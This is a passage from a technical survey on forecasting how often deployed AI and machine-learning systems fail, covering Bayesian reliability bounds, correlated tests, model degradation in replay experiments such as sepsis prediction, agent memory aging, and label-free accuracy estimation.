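| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |

The worst-case prior makes the required failure-free test about ten times longer. When all failure probabilities are treated as equally likely, most of the prior belief is in values so high that a few hundred demands without a failure rule them out. The worst-case prior puts almost all the belief at a single failure probability, about 1 in 4,200 by their formula. That is low enough for the software to pass a long test, but high enough that a failure in the next 46 demands remains a concern.

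Salako and Muhammad's numbers also limit Littlewood and Wright's argument, because they show that the prior affects which policy is more cautious. Under the worst-case prior, a developer who restarts the count after a failure needs 46,861 more demands. If the failure came on the 20,000th demand, a developer who keeps the record needs only 32,320 more. Under this prior, restarting is stricter whenever the failure comes after the 5,459th demand.

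### Tests that pass together

So far we have assumed that each test passes or fails independently of the others, which may be wrong. A self-driving car that enters heavy fog may make several mistakes in a row, and software that corrupts its own internal state may keep failing.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this by adding a second unknown, λ, the chance that one failure is followed immediately by another. If λ equals the overall failure probability x, the tests are independent. If λ is higher than x, failures and successes both come in clusters. In the extreme case λ = 1, every test has the same result as the one before it, so a system that passes the first test passes all the rest. The chance of seeing no failures is then 1 − x, however many tests are run.

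A system that fails at random on 1 test in 100,000 has about a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests without a failure. A system with a 10% failure probability has a 90% chance if its failures are perfectly clustered, meaning that it fails either every test or none. A failure-free result is therefore evidence for the less reliable system over the more reliable one.

In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor who assumes independence can be 99% confident after 100,000 clean tests that the failure probability is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the same assessor gives just a 0.35% prior probability to positive correlation, the bound rises to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher. In their companion paper, they prove that if an assessor with a continuous prior allows any chance of positive correlation, conservative confidence eventually falls towards zero as clean tests accumulate.

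A flawed test can produce perfect clustering. If the checking procedure misses real failures, or the test set contains only easy cases, the system passes test after test no matter how unreliable it is. A very long run of successes might therefore be a reason to inspect the test. A few failures can help, since they show that the procedure can detect failures and that the results aren't perfectly clustered.

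The assessor may also have grounds to believe that very simple software contains no faults. Confidence then keeps growing with each failure-free test, up to a limit that depends on the remaining doubt. Salako and Zhao think this is plausible for a nuclear protection system but not for the machine-learning software in a self-driving car.

### When the inputs or the failure rate change after the test

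An engineer who uses any of these bounds as a forecast has to assume that the test inputs follow the operational profile and that the failure rate stays constant after release, and the forecast can be wrong if either assumption is false.

Suppose the test leaves out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, and the system fails on 20% of those requests. They alone add 2 failures per 1,000 requests, twice the bound the engineers thought they had established. A random sample of 3,000 requests would have included about 30 of them, with about six failures, but a test that excludes them would not reveal the problem even with 3 million requests. Repeating prompts causes a related error. If engineers run the same 300 prompts ten times each, and the system nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, they have tested about 300 requests rather than 3,000. If they see no failures,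 the test supports a failure rate below 1 in 100.

Even with a perfect sample, the bound describes the failure rate at the time of the test. Suppose the rate is exactly at the bound of 1 in 1,000 on release day and then grows by 5% a month. After two years it is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times 1.05^{24}\approx\frac{3.2}{1{,}000}$$

If the system handles 3,000 requests a month, it fails about 134 times over those two years. With a constant failure rate, the expected number would be at most 72.

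| Monthly growth in the failure rate | Failures per 1,000 requests after one year | Failures per 1,000 requests after two years | Failure-free test requests needed to keep the two-year rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3,000 |
| 2% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4,800 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 3.2 | 9,700 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 9.8 | 29,500 |

The last column shows that engineers can compensate for growth with a longer test, but they first have to know the growth rate, which a test on a single date can't reveal.

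Butler and Finelli also point out in a footnote that if the failure probability changes over time, engineers have to estimate it separately for each time of interest. That takes even more testing than the amounts the paper already calls infeasible.

### Carrying a good record over to new conditions

Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to a failure rate that may change once. For example, a company might have tested its cars in City A without a fatality and want to operate them in City B. The same mathematics covers a new software version, or winter driving after a summer of testing. The assessor also asserts a probability φ that the failure rate in the new conditions is no higher than in the old ones.

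The results are very sensitive to φ. Suppose the prior confidence that the cars meet the engineering goal is 90%, and they then drive 69 million miles in City A without a fatality. This is enough to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe there as human drivers.

| Confidence that City B is no worse than City A | Further fatality-free miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
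| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the cars need more miles in City B than they needed in City A, despite their good record. The assessor has to allow for a 20% chance that City B is worse, and in the worst case the cars are almost perfect in City A but slightly worse than human drivers in City B. Miles in City A can't rule this out. Beyond some point, more safe miles in City A even increase the number needed in City B, because they raise the probability that the cars are almost perfect in City A, as the worst case requires.

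If City B stands for the same city two years later, φ is the assessor's confidence that the system has not degraded. The method takes this confidence as an input, although it is what a forecaster wants to find out. The method does show how much this assumption matters, since a doubt of just 1% adds 19 million miles to the testing required. The model also treats each city's failure rate as constant, so it fits a single change better than a slow drift. The model of correlated tests has a similar limit. Salako and Zhao note that it can't represent dependence that changes over time, for example after software updates.

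A downward trend in failures across earlier versions may suggest that the next update will reduce them too. Zhao and colleagues consider estimating φ from this trend useful for planning tests but unsafe as a basis for approving a system. Failures can trend downward even if some updates made the system worse, and the latest update, which is the one in use, may have raised the failure rate sharply. The failure rate forecast from the trend would stay just as low until the next failure occurred.

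## Replay experiments on how performance changes with age and use

In a replay experiment, researchers freeze a model trained on data up to some past date and test it on later records. They can repeat this with many starting dates to plot error against the model's age. For example, the hospital could train a sepsis score on admissions from 2015 and test it on admissions from each year up to 2020. It would learn how such a score degrades over five years without waiting five years. A forecaster who uses that rate of degradation has to assume that the coming years will resemble the past ones.

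### Twenty thousand simulated releases

Vela, Sharp and colleagues reported the broadest experiment of this kind in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). They collected 32 datasets, each covering several years: flight delays at 15 US airports, next-day closing prices of 11 stocks, patients' waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and next-day temperature and humidity in Basel. They tried four standard types of model on each dataset, giving 128 pairs of model and dataset. The types were a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting (which, like a random forest, combines many decision trees) and a neural network.

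For each pair they simulated 20,000 releases. Each simulation picked a random release date t₀ and a random age dT, trained the model on the year of data before t₀, and tested it on data from dT days later. The maximum age was half the length of the dataset. They measured performance by the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, and divided the later error by the error at release:

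$$E_{rel}(dT)=\frac{MSE(t_0+dT)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a value of 2 means its squared error has doubled.

Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs and describe several patterns. In the gradual pattern, error grew no faster than linearly and sometimes fell again. In the explosive pattern, a model worked well for a long time, about a year for one neural network, and then quickly got much worse. In other pairs, errors varied more between simulated releases as the models aged, so the typical release could still perform well while others had large errors.

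In some cases, error also rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, even for waiting times and flight delays, where the raw data showed no obvious seasons. The error of a neural network trained on three months of weather data had stronger cycles and higher peaks than that of the same network trained on a full year. When error follows such a cycle, a measurement six months after release could poorly predict the error at twelve months.

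### How to read the 91%

The paper doesn't state how much the error had to rise, or at what age, for a pair to count as degraded. A 5% rise in the median error and a tenfold rise might both count. The figure therefore shows only that most pairs got worse in some sense, not by how much.

Airports and stocks supply 26 of the 32 datasets, and so 104 of the 128 pairs. These 26 datasets aren't independent pieces of evidence, because flights from different US airports share airlines and storms, and stocks share a market. About 12 pairs didn't degrade. If all of them were among the 24 weather and hospital pairs, only about half of those 24 would have degraded. The two stable examples that the paper describes in detail do come from patient and weather data. The 20,000 simulations also overlap, since they draw repeatedly on the same few years of records.

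Vela and colleagues kept only pairs of models and datasets in which the new model explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome, because developers would be unlikely to release a model that performed badly. Selecting for good early results can make later ones look worse, but this effect is probably small because the median relative error was close to 1 at low ages. They also excluded datasets in which the outcome changed abruptly, so the results probably understate degradation where abrupt changes happen.

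The same rise in squared error can raise the failure rate by very different amounts, depending on how large an error counts as a failure. For example, if a model's errors in predicting waiting times follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, doubling the mean squared error raises the standard deviation to about 7.1 minutes. For a clinic that counts errors of more than 15 minutes as failures, the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to 3.4% of patients, about twelve times as many. With a 5-minute limit, it would rise from 32% to 48%.

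For these reasons, the 91% isn't the share of deployed systems that will fail, or even degrade. The pairs weren't a random sample of systems in use, and the simulations didn't include retraining after release. A more useful quantity for forecasting is the share of simulated releases of a given age whose error is still less than double its original value, which Vela and colleagues plot for two of their datasets. An operator could replace "double" with its own requirement to estimate the chance that a model of a given age still meets it.

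### Whether distribution shift explains the degradation

Vela and colleagues argue that degradation is a separate phenomenon that changes in the data can trigger but can't fully explain. Their best evidence is a pair of models trained on the same weather data. The neural network broke down after a year, while the linear regression stayed accurate. They also point to a model of patient waiting times that remained accurate despite a downward drift in the data. So measuring how far the data have drifted isn't enough to predict how much a particular model will degrade.

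But this doesn't mean that a frozen model can degrade without any shift. If the system stays at s₀, the change in its expected failure rate is

$$R(t)-R(0)=\mathbb{E}_{P_t}\left[\ell(s_0(x),y)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\left[\ell(s_0(x),y)\right]$$

which is zero when P_t and P_0 are the same, and the same holds for squared error. Some change in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them is therefore necessary. The choice of model determines how much harm the change does.

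The paper also argues that random release dates minimise the influence of long-term drift. Random dates average out the peculiarities of any one date, but every simulated release still spans dT days of change. The researchers screened the datasets by checking that a plot of the outcome was smooth, but a smooth plot can hide a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

Some models can fail even when the trend in the data is visible and steady. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a stock price higher than any in that data. If the price keeps rising, the forest's error keeps growing, while a linear regression can follow the trend upwards. This might account for some of the explosive cases, which, according to the paper, occurred in data with moderate and predictable growth. A forecaster therefore needs to replay the actual model that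 will go into service, because another model's curve on the same data may look very different.

### Sepsis models over a decade

Replays of medical models show how much the inputs matter. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) used 2008–2019 intensive-care records of about 50,000 patients at a Boston hospital to build models that predict sepsis six hours ahead. The models used the kinds of input that the companies Epic and Dascena had published for their commercial tools. Epic's inputs include diagnoses, laboratory results and medication, while Dascena's are six vital signs and the patient's age. The researchers trained two models on each set of inputs: a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which reads the measurements hour by hour.

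The performance measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen septic patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. All the models in this table were trained on data from patients treated in 2008–2010.

| Inputs and model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
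| Epic's inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena's inputs, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena's inputs, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

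The neural network with Epic's inputs fell almost to chance. In October 2015 the hospital had switched its diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to its successor, ICD-10, and a model trained on the old codes couldn't use the new ones. When Yang and colleagues removed the diagnosis codes and retrained, the network's drop over the decade shrank from 0.204 to 0.045. They conclude that the switch was a major cause of the degradation. This is convincing for the neural network but not for the logistic regression, which lost 0.08 with or without the codes.

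The labels also changed, partly because staff changed how they tested patients. The study's definition of sepsis requires that doctors suspect an infection, which the records show as orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. Over the years, staff took fewer cultures in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours.

Developers commonly test a model by mixing all the years together and splitting the patients at random, which would not have revealed this degradation. When the researchers ran that test, the network with Epic's inputs scored 0.787. Not every model degraded, even at this hospital. A neural network that predicted death in intensive care, also trained on data from 2008–2010, improved from 0.745 to 0.777 over the same years.

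A large fall in AUC can come with only a small rise in the failure rate per patient. Suppose the scores of septic and other patients follow two bell curves of equal width, 10% of patients are septic, and the cutoff gives false alerts for 20% of the rest. If AUC falls from 0.729 to 0.525, the share of septic patients caught drops from 51% to 23%, but total failures, counting both missed cases and false alerts, rise only from 23% to 26% of all patients. The total changes little because most failures are false alerts, which stay constant in this example. A hospital that cares mostly about missed sepsis should forecast missed cases separately.

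These models are not the companies' own, and nobody retrained them during the replay. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) states that sepsis tools are frequently retrained, so a decade without an update is probably a worst case. The replay still shows what an operator would risk by neglecting updates.

### Comparing an old model with a fresh one

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, measured age differently. They predicted suicide attempts within a year from the records of psychiatric patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. For each calendar year t, they compared a model trained in that year with one trained Δ years earlier, both tested on patients from year t. Their aging effect is

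$$A(\Delta)=\underset{t}{\text{mean}}\left[\frac{F_t-O_t}{F_t-0.5}\right]$$

where F_t is the fresh model's AUC, O_t is the old model's, and the mean covers every year t for which both models exist. The denominator is the fresh model's advantage over chance. If the fresh model has an AUC of 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the old model has lost 0.03 of 0.30, or 10%.

Testing both models on the same patients removes the effect of some years being harder to predict than others, which can be large. Among models each trained on a single year's data, fresh ones averaged an AUC of 0.763 on patients from their own year, while older ones averaged 0.829 on patients from 2020. A hospital that followed one model from year to year could therefore have seen the model's AUC rise even though its aging effect was positive. So A(Δ) measures how much an operator would gain by retraining, not how much the failure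 rate has risen. Measuring that rise requires comparing the old model with its own earlier performance, as Vela and colleagues do.

Xiong and colleagues used this measure to test their training method, ADAPT, which assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of past and present. ADAPT fits a model to each past year, keeps the mixtures of these models that still work reasonably well on current patients, and chooses the model with the smallest worst-case loss across those mixtures. The researchers compared it with pooling all past data, with TransGLM, which uses information from similar past years, and with Maximin, which guards against the worst case without favouring current patients.

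| Training method | Average AUC when fresh | Aging effect after 2 years | Aging effect after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Pooled data | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Maximin's performance fell least over eight years, but it started with the lowest AUC, so a small decline alone isn't a reason to choose a model. When the researchers applied the same models to patients at Duke University's hospitals, ADAPT's performance again fell least after two years, by 2.6%. TransGLM's fell by 24.8% after eight years there, compared with 18.0% in Boston.

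The eight-year figures are based on only three pairs of years, because the training years run from 2010 to 2020. All three pairs span the 2015 change in diagnosis codes, so the figures may reflect that change more than a general rate of aging.

### Whether anyone can extrapolate the curve

Forecasters would like to extend a replay curve into future years. The simplest alternative is to assume that performance won't change, and a forecasting method is useful only if it is more accurate than that assumption.

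Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested a related idea on model weights. They trained models on successive months or years of data and tried to construct, from the past versions alone, one that would work better on future data than the latest version does. The tasks included predicting and summarising news text, classifying satellite images, and sorting academic papers. One method averaged the past versions. Another extended their latest direction of change:

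$$\tilde\theta_{t+\delta}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}$$

where θ_t stands for the latest weights, Δt for the time since the previous version, δ for how far ahead the forecast looks, and α for the size of the step.

No method consistently beat the latest version. Slightly shrinking all its weights helped on the news tasks but did poorly on several others. Extrapolation usually did worse than leaving the weights alone. To find out why, Madaan and colleagues chose the step size α using future data, which would not be available in a real forecast. The best value fluctuated over time and was sometimes negative, meaning that the best step was opposite to the trend.

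This experiment extrapolated weights, and error rates might be easier to predict because they are single numbers. Yang and colleagues report ten series of AUCs that allow a small check: the six in the table, two for predicting death in intensive care and two for predicting long stays. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2013 uses the first two values in each series to predict the value for 2017–2019. Extending the straight line misses by 0.056 on average, and assuming no change from 2011–2013 misses by 0.062. The line's small advantage comes entirely from the two models of long stays. For the neural network with Epic's inputs, extending the line gives 0.711 and assuming no change gives 0.723, but the actual value was 0.525. Neither method could have predicted the change of codes, although a hospital administrator might have.

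The aging effects in Boston are also nonlinear. Multiplying each method's two-year loss by four overestimates its eight-year loss in every row of the table, by 35% to 170%. For TransGLM at Duke, the same calculation gives 22.7%, slightly below the actual 24.8%.

None of these studies demonstrates a method that reliably predicts future performance better than assuming no change. ADAPT produced models that lasted longer, which may be more useful to a hospital than a good forecast, but Xiong and colleagues didn't use it to predict how fast a model would decline. To test a forecasting method properly, researchers would fit the age curve on the first part of an archive, predict the rest, and compare the prediction's accuracy with that of assuming no change.

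### Degradation through use

For agents whose memory degrades with use, the relevant experiment replays sessions instead of years. The agent-memory results from Zhu and colleagues mentioned earlier come from such a test, AgingBench, which covers six scenarios, including a research assistant, a record of project decisions and a travel planner. The researchers ran the ten memory systems with six language models, in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each.

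A program writes the sessions. The simulated user might mention a library membership number in session 1, then an uncle's number and a cousin's in later sessions. Other details, such as the user's coworking space, change repeatedly. At fixed checkpoints, the agent answers questions from memory, and a rule checks the answers against a key. The benchmark separates four mechanisms, each with its own measure of loss.

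| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Measure of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The agent drops details when it writes or rewrites its memory | Share of facts missing from memory at the last checkpoint |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Drop in accuracy on facts still in memory |
| Revision | The agent gives an outdated value | Share of changed details answered with an old version |
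| Maintenance | An operational event, such as a change of model, removes stored facts | Extra share of facts lost, compared with a run without the event |

The main runs lasted 50 sessions, and the user stated all the tested facts in the first eight. In the maintenance runs, another model took over writing the memory at session 30. The next table gives the losses for six of the systems with GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model. Interference and maintenance losses are in percentage points.

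| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word history with a search tool | 0% | 37 | 54% | Not applicable |
| Notebook that the model edits | 9% | 3 | 6% | 18 |
| Summary rewritten after every session | 56% | 21 | 13% | 24 |
| Latest session plus a summary of older ones | 97% | 17 | 4% | −1 |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 | 85% | 0 |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 | 9% | 0 |

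Systems that store everything lose no facts, but they often return an old version or someone else's number. Systems that rewrite their memory within a word limit keep track of recent values better but forget facts that never changed. A single "aging rate" for agents would average over these opposite weaknesses, so it would depend on the mix of questions users ask.

A better model improves only the parts of the memory system that the model itself handles. With the model-edited notebook, accuracy on facts at session 50 was 19% for the older GPT-4o mini and 87% for GPT-6 Luna. With the searchable history, it was 58% and 62%, because the search tool determines what the model reads. An upgrade can also make memory worse. In the design that summarises older sessions, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Haiku 5.5 after Haiku 4.5 had built the memory caused an extra loss of 64 percentage points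 of stored facts. Testing the new model on a fresh memory wouldn't reveal this loss.

Some questions remained hard for GPT-6 Luna even when it could read the whole history. In runs of 200 sessions, it correctly named the current value of a detail 94% of the time after 6 versions and 83% of the time after 30. It correctly counted the versions 92% of the time after 6 but only 6% of the time after 30.

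Individual agents didn't follow the average curve smoothly. One agent's notebook kept growing until, after session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left 5. In another run, a user's favourite cosmetics brand moved towards the end of a growing summary, until the summary exceeded its word limit and the system cut off the end. Losses also varied widely between simulated users. For the summary rewritten after every session, the average maintenance loss was 24 points with a standard deviation of 50. An operator with thousands of agents could plan around such an average, but it is a poor guide to what one user will experience.

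### Locating the fault by substitution

The same wrong answer can have different causes. To find them, Zhu and colleagues replaced parts of the memory system with oracles. An oracle here is a perfect stand-in for a component, unlike the judging procedure that Zhao calls by the same name. They asked each question under three conditions:

1. The agent uses its own memory and its own search.
2. A perfect search returns every relevant entry from the agent's own memory, including competing values.
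3. The agent receives the relevant passages from the original sessions, again including competing values.

If Acc₁, Acc₂ and Acc₃ are the accuracies under these conditions, the errors split into

$$1-Acc_1=\underbrace{(Acc_2-Acc_1)}_{\text{search}}+\underbrace{(Acc_3-Acc_2)}_{\text{writing}}+\underbrace{(1-Acc_3)}_{\text{use}}$$

For example, if an agent scored 60%, 75% and 95%, search would account for 15 points of error, writing for 20, and the model's use of the right information for 5.

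In one case, seven memory systems had to name the bank that a user's budgeting app worked with. Six named the bank linked to another person's app. A perfect search corrected three of the six answers. The other three systems had stored too little or had muddled the facts, and only the original passages helped. An operator who saw only the six identical answers might buy a better search tool and fix only half of them.

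The split is less exact than the formula suggests. When GPT-6 Luna received only the relevant passages, its error rate at session 50 was about 2% to 3%. When the researchers mixed the same passages into what the agent had been reading, the error rate for one system, Mem0, rose from 4% at session 8 to 20% at session 50. The surrounding text may therefore cause some of the errors that the formula attributes to searching or writing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat the results as signs of a likely fault.

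Flawed questions can't explain much of the measured decline. A strong model with the full history answered 99% of the questions correctly, and an audit flagged 3.7% as faulty. But the direct questions probably make the agents look more reliable than they are. The agents were less accurate when asked to do a task that depended on the same fact, such as writing an email to "my current nutritionist", and most of their failed replies still looked complete.

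### Events that a replay leaves out

A replay treats past events as fixed, but a deployed system changes what its users do. Suppose 100 patients are on course to develop sepsis, and a risk score flags 80 of them. Doctors treat those 80 early and prevent sepsis in 40. The records then show 60 septic patients, of whom the score flagged 40, so its detection rate appears to be 67% instead of 80%. The 40 patients who avoided sepsis appear as false alerts. Training or testing a later model on these records repeats the error.

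*High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) explains that running a model silently on live patients can measure its accuracy on incoming cases but can't establish how doctors would act on its output. That requires observing systems whose users see the results. AgingBench can't show how users would respond either, because its sessions follow a script regardless of what the agent remembers. A real user who noticed a wrong membership number might correct it and so repair the agent's memory.

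Archives also omit rare events. If a certain kind of shock happens on average once in 20 years, at random times, a ten-year archive has about a 61% chance of containing none. Replaying the same ten years from more starting dates doesn't add the missing events. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that ADAPT's assumptions don't cover unprecedented events such as a new pandemic.

Zhu and colleagues have not yet checked the results from their generated sessions against records from real use. The pace of those sessions is a particular problem. Their 50-session runs contain as much competing material as they would normally spread over 200 sessions, and each changing detail goes through 24 versions. Few people would change a detail such as their coworking space that often in 50 conversations. Like an accelerated wear test in engineering, the runs expose weaknesses quickly, but predicting a lifetime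 from them requires a conversion factor. Operators could estimate that factor from their own logs by counting how often users mention similar facts and how often they change old ones.

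## Tests of methods that estimate accuracy without labels

Replay experiments show how a model degraded in the past, but an operator also wants to know how often a system is failing today, before today's labels arrive. Several methods estimate this from the new inputs and the system's outputs. They usually report accuracy, the share of correct outputs. If every wrong output counts as a failure, the failure rate per output is 100% minus the accuracy.

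No method of estimating accuracy without labels can work for every kind of shift, because the new inputs alone don't determine the right answers. Tests can still measure how far off the estimates are for the shifts that researchers have tried.

### Four ways to get an accuracy figure

Most of the methods start from the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own answer. If a sepsis model estimates a patient's risk at 10% and answers "no sepsis", its confidence is 90%.

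Average confidence estimates accuracy as the mean confidence over n new cases, where c_i is the confidence for case i:

$$\hat A_{AC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

If the model is overconfident, this estimate is too high. Difference of confidences starts instead from the accuracy on labelled test cases and subtracts the fall in average confidence since then:

$$\hat A_{DoC}=A_{test}-\left(\bar c_{test}-\bar c_{new}\right)$$

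This corrects for overconfidence that already existed in testing, but not for overconfidence that develops later.

Average thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues proposed, takes three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled test cases.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of test cases above it equals that accuracy.
3. Estimate the accuracy on new cases as the share of them above the same threshold.

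Suppose a model gives these confidences on ten test cases and ten new ones, each sorted from highest to lowest.

| Confidence on test cases | Answer on test cases | Confidence on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Correct | 97% |
| 98% | Correct | 95% |
| 96% | Correct | 91% |
| 95% | Correct | 88% |
| 93% | Wrong | 82% |
| 90% | Correct | 78% |
| 88% | Correct | 72% |
| 80% | Correct | 68% |
| 70% | Correct | 61% |
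| 60% | Wrong | 55% |

The model answered eight test cases correctly, so eight test cases have to be above the threshold. Any value between 70% and 80% works, such as 75%. Six of the new cases are above 75%, so the estimated accuracy is 60%.

The other two formulas give estimates of 79% and 72%. The first is the average confidence on the new cases. The second, difference of confidences, subtracts 8 points from the 80% accuracy on the test cases, because average confidence fell from 87% on those cases to 79% on the new ones. Only labels could show which of the three estimates is closest.

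The threshold doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones. In the test data, a wrong answer at 93% is above it and a correct answer at 70% is below it. The total comes out right because these two cases cancel. In general,

$$\hat A_{ATC}-A=\frac{(\text{wrong answers above the threshold})-(\text{correct answers below it})}{n}$$

where A is the true accuracy. Step 2 makes the difference zero on the test cases. It stays zero on new cases only if confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers remain equally common.

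In the fourth method, developers train the same kind of model twice on the same data, with different random choices during training, and use the share of new cases on which the two models disagree as the estimated error rate. Suppose that, for each chart in a group, 90% of models trained this way would answer "no sepsis" and 10% would answer "sepsis". Two such models disagree on 18% of these charts (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If 90% of the patients are free of sepsis, a single model is also wrong on 18% of the charts. The estimate therefore also depends on a kind of calibration, because the split among the models has to match the split among the patients.

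The method also needs the two models to make different mistakes. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that models with the same design and training data may make the same errors when conditions change. If two models fail on the same 10 cases in 100 and each also fails on 2 that the other gets right, each has an error rate of 12%, but they disagree on only 4% of cases.

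### Results on images and short texts

In 2022, Garg and colleagues compared these methods on a wide range of image and text classifiers. They recalibrated each model's confidence on ordinary labelled data, estimated its accuracy on shifted data without labels, and then used the labels to calculate the error of the estimate. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points. The last two rows are averages over four datasets.

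| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), collected again | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| The same, with noise or blur added | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| The same, with noise or blur added | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images, natural shift | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
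| Product reviews, natural shift | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments, natural shift | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Image categories, same subtypes as in training | 12.9 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 6.6 |
| Image categories, new subtypes | 26.0 | 25.4 | 24.2 | 11.7 |

Thresholded confidence has the smallest error in every row. For both photograph collections, its error is smaller under natural shifts than under added noise or blur. Those natural shifts may have been milder, though, and the natural shift in online comments produced an error of 7.1 points, so the results don't show that natural shifts are easier in general.

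Every method's error roughly doubled when the test data contained new subtypes. In those tests, a model learned a broad category from some of its subtypes and then had to recognise others, as if it had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then shown different ones. A hospital that starts to admit a new kind of patient would face a similar problem.

Developers can try to correct an estimator with labelled examples of earlier shifts. Garg and colleagues tried this on one set of animal images. They fitted a line relating difference of confidences to true accuracy, using shifts that involved only familiar subtypes. This reduced the error in estimated accuracy on new subtypes from 24.4 to 13.3 percentage points, but thresholded confidence had an error of only 10.2 points without this correction.

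Disagreement did worst on the two text datasets, possibly because both copies of each text classifier started from the same pretrained language model and so may have shared many of their errors.

### Why average confidence sometimes wins

Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) ranked the methods differently in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*. They first proved that a model's average confidence matches its accuracy, on average, if the model is calibrated on the new data. When a model is calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other level, so its mean confidence equals its expected accuracy. The mix of easy and hard cases can change in any way, as long as the model stays calibrated.

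Under the same assumption, they derive a confidence interval. Each answer is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability c_i. If the tosses are independent, the number of correct answers follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which describes a sum of coin tosses with different probabilities. The standard deviation of the accuracy in a batch is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i(1-c_i)}$$

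For a batch of 500 cases with the same mix of confidences as the ten new cases above, the 95% interval is about 79% plus or minus 3.4 points.

In simulations with batches of 100 to 500 cases, these intervals contained the true accuracy roughly 95% of the time. The researchers drew each confidence first and then made the answer correct with that probability, which guaranteed that the confidences were calibrated. The simulations therefore test the formula but not the assumption of calibration.

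Thresholded confidence consistently underestimated accuracy in the same simulations. In an extreme case, a calibrated model gives every new answer 70% confidence, so its true accuracy is 70%. If the threshold is 75%, no answer passes, and the method estimates 0% accuracy.

Kivimäki and colleagues then trained seven types of model, whose calibration was not guaranteed, on two artificial problems. A straight line separated the two classes in one problem, and a curved boundary separated them in the other. Hard cases made up 20% of the training data, and the researchers raised their share to as much as 60% in the test data without changing the right answers. They estimated accuracy from batches of 500 cases because an operator usually has hundreds of recent cases, while many earlier tests used tens of thousands. The table shows some results at the largest shift, after recalibration on ordinary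 labelled data. All values except the accuracies are in percentage points.

| Model and boundary | Accuracy before and after the shift | Fall | Error of average confidence | Error of difference of confidences | Error of thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, straight | 91.7% to 88.7% | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Gradient boosting, straight | 91.7% to 88.6% | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
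| Gradient boosting, curved | 92.0% to 87.0% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Random forest, curved | 90.6% to 84.4% | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Logistic regression, curved | 80.1% to 51.8% | 28.3 | 26.8 | 26.7 | 43.9 |

Assuming no change gives an error roughly equal to the fall in accuracy, and Kivimäki and colleagues require any usable estimator to beat this baseline. Average confidence beats it easily in the first four rows, with errors close to the 1 point that chance alone would cause in a batch of 500. With a straight boundary, thresholded confidence had about twice the baseline's error.

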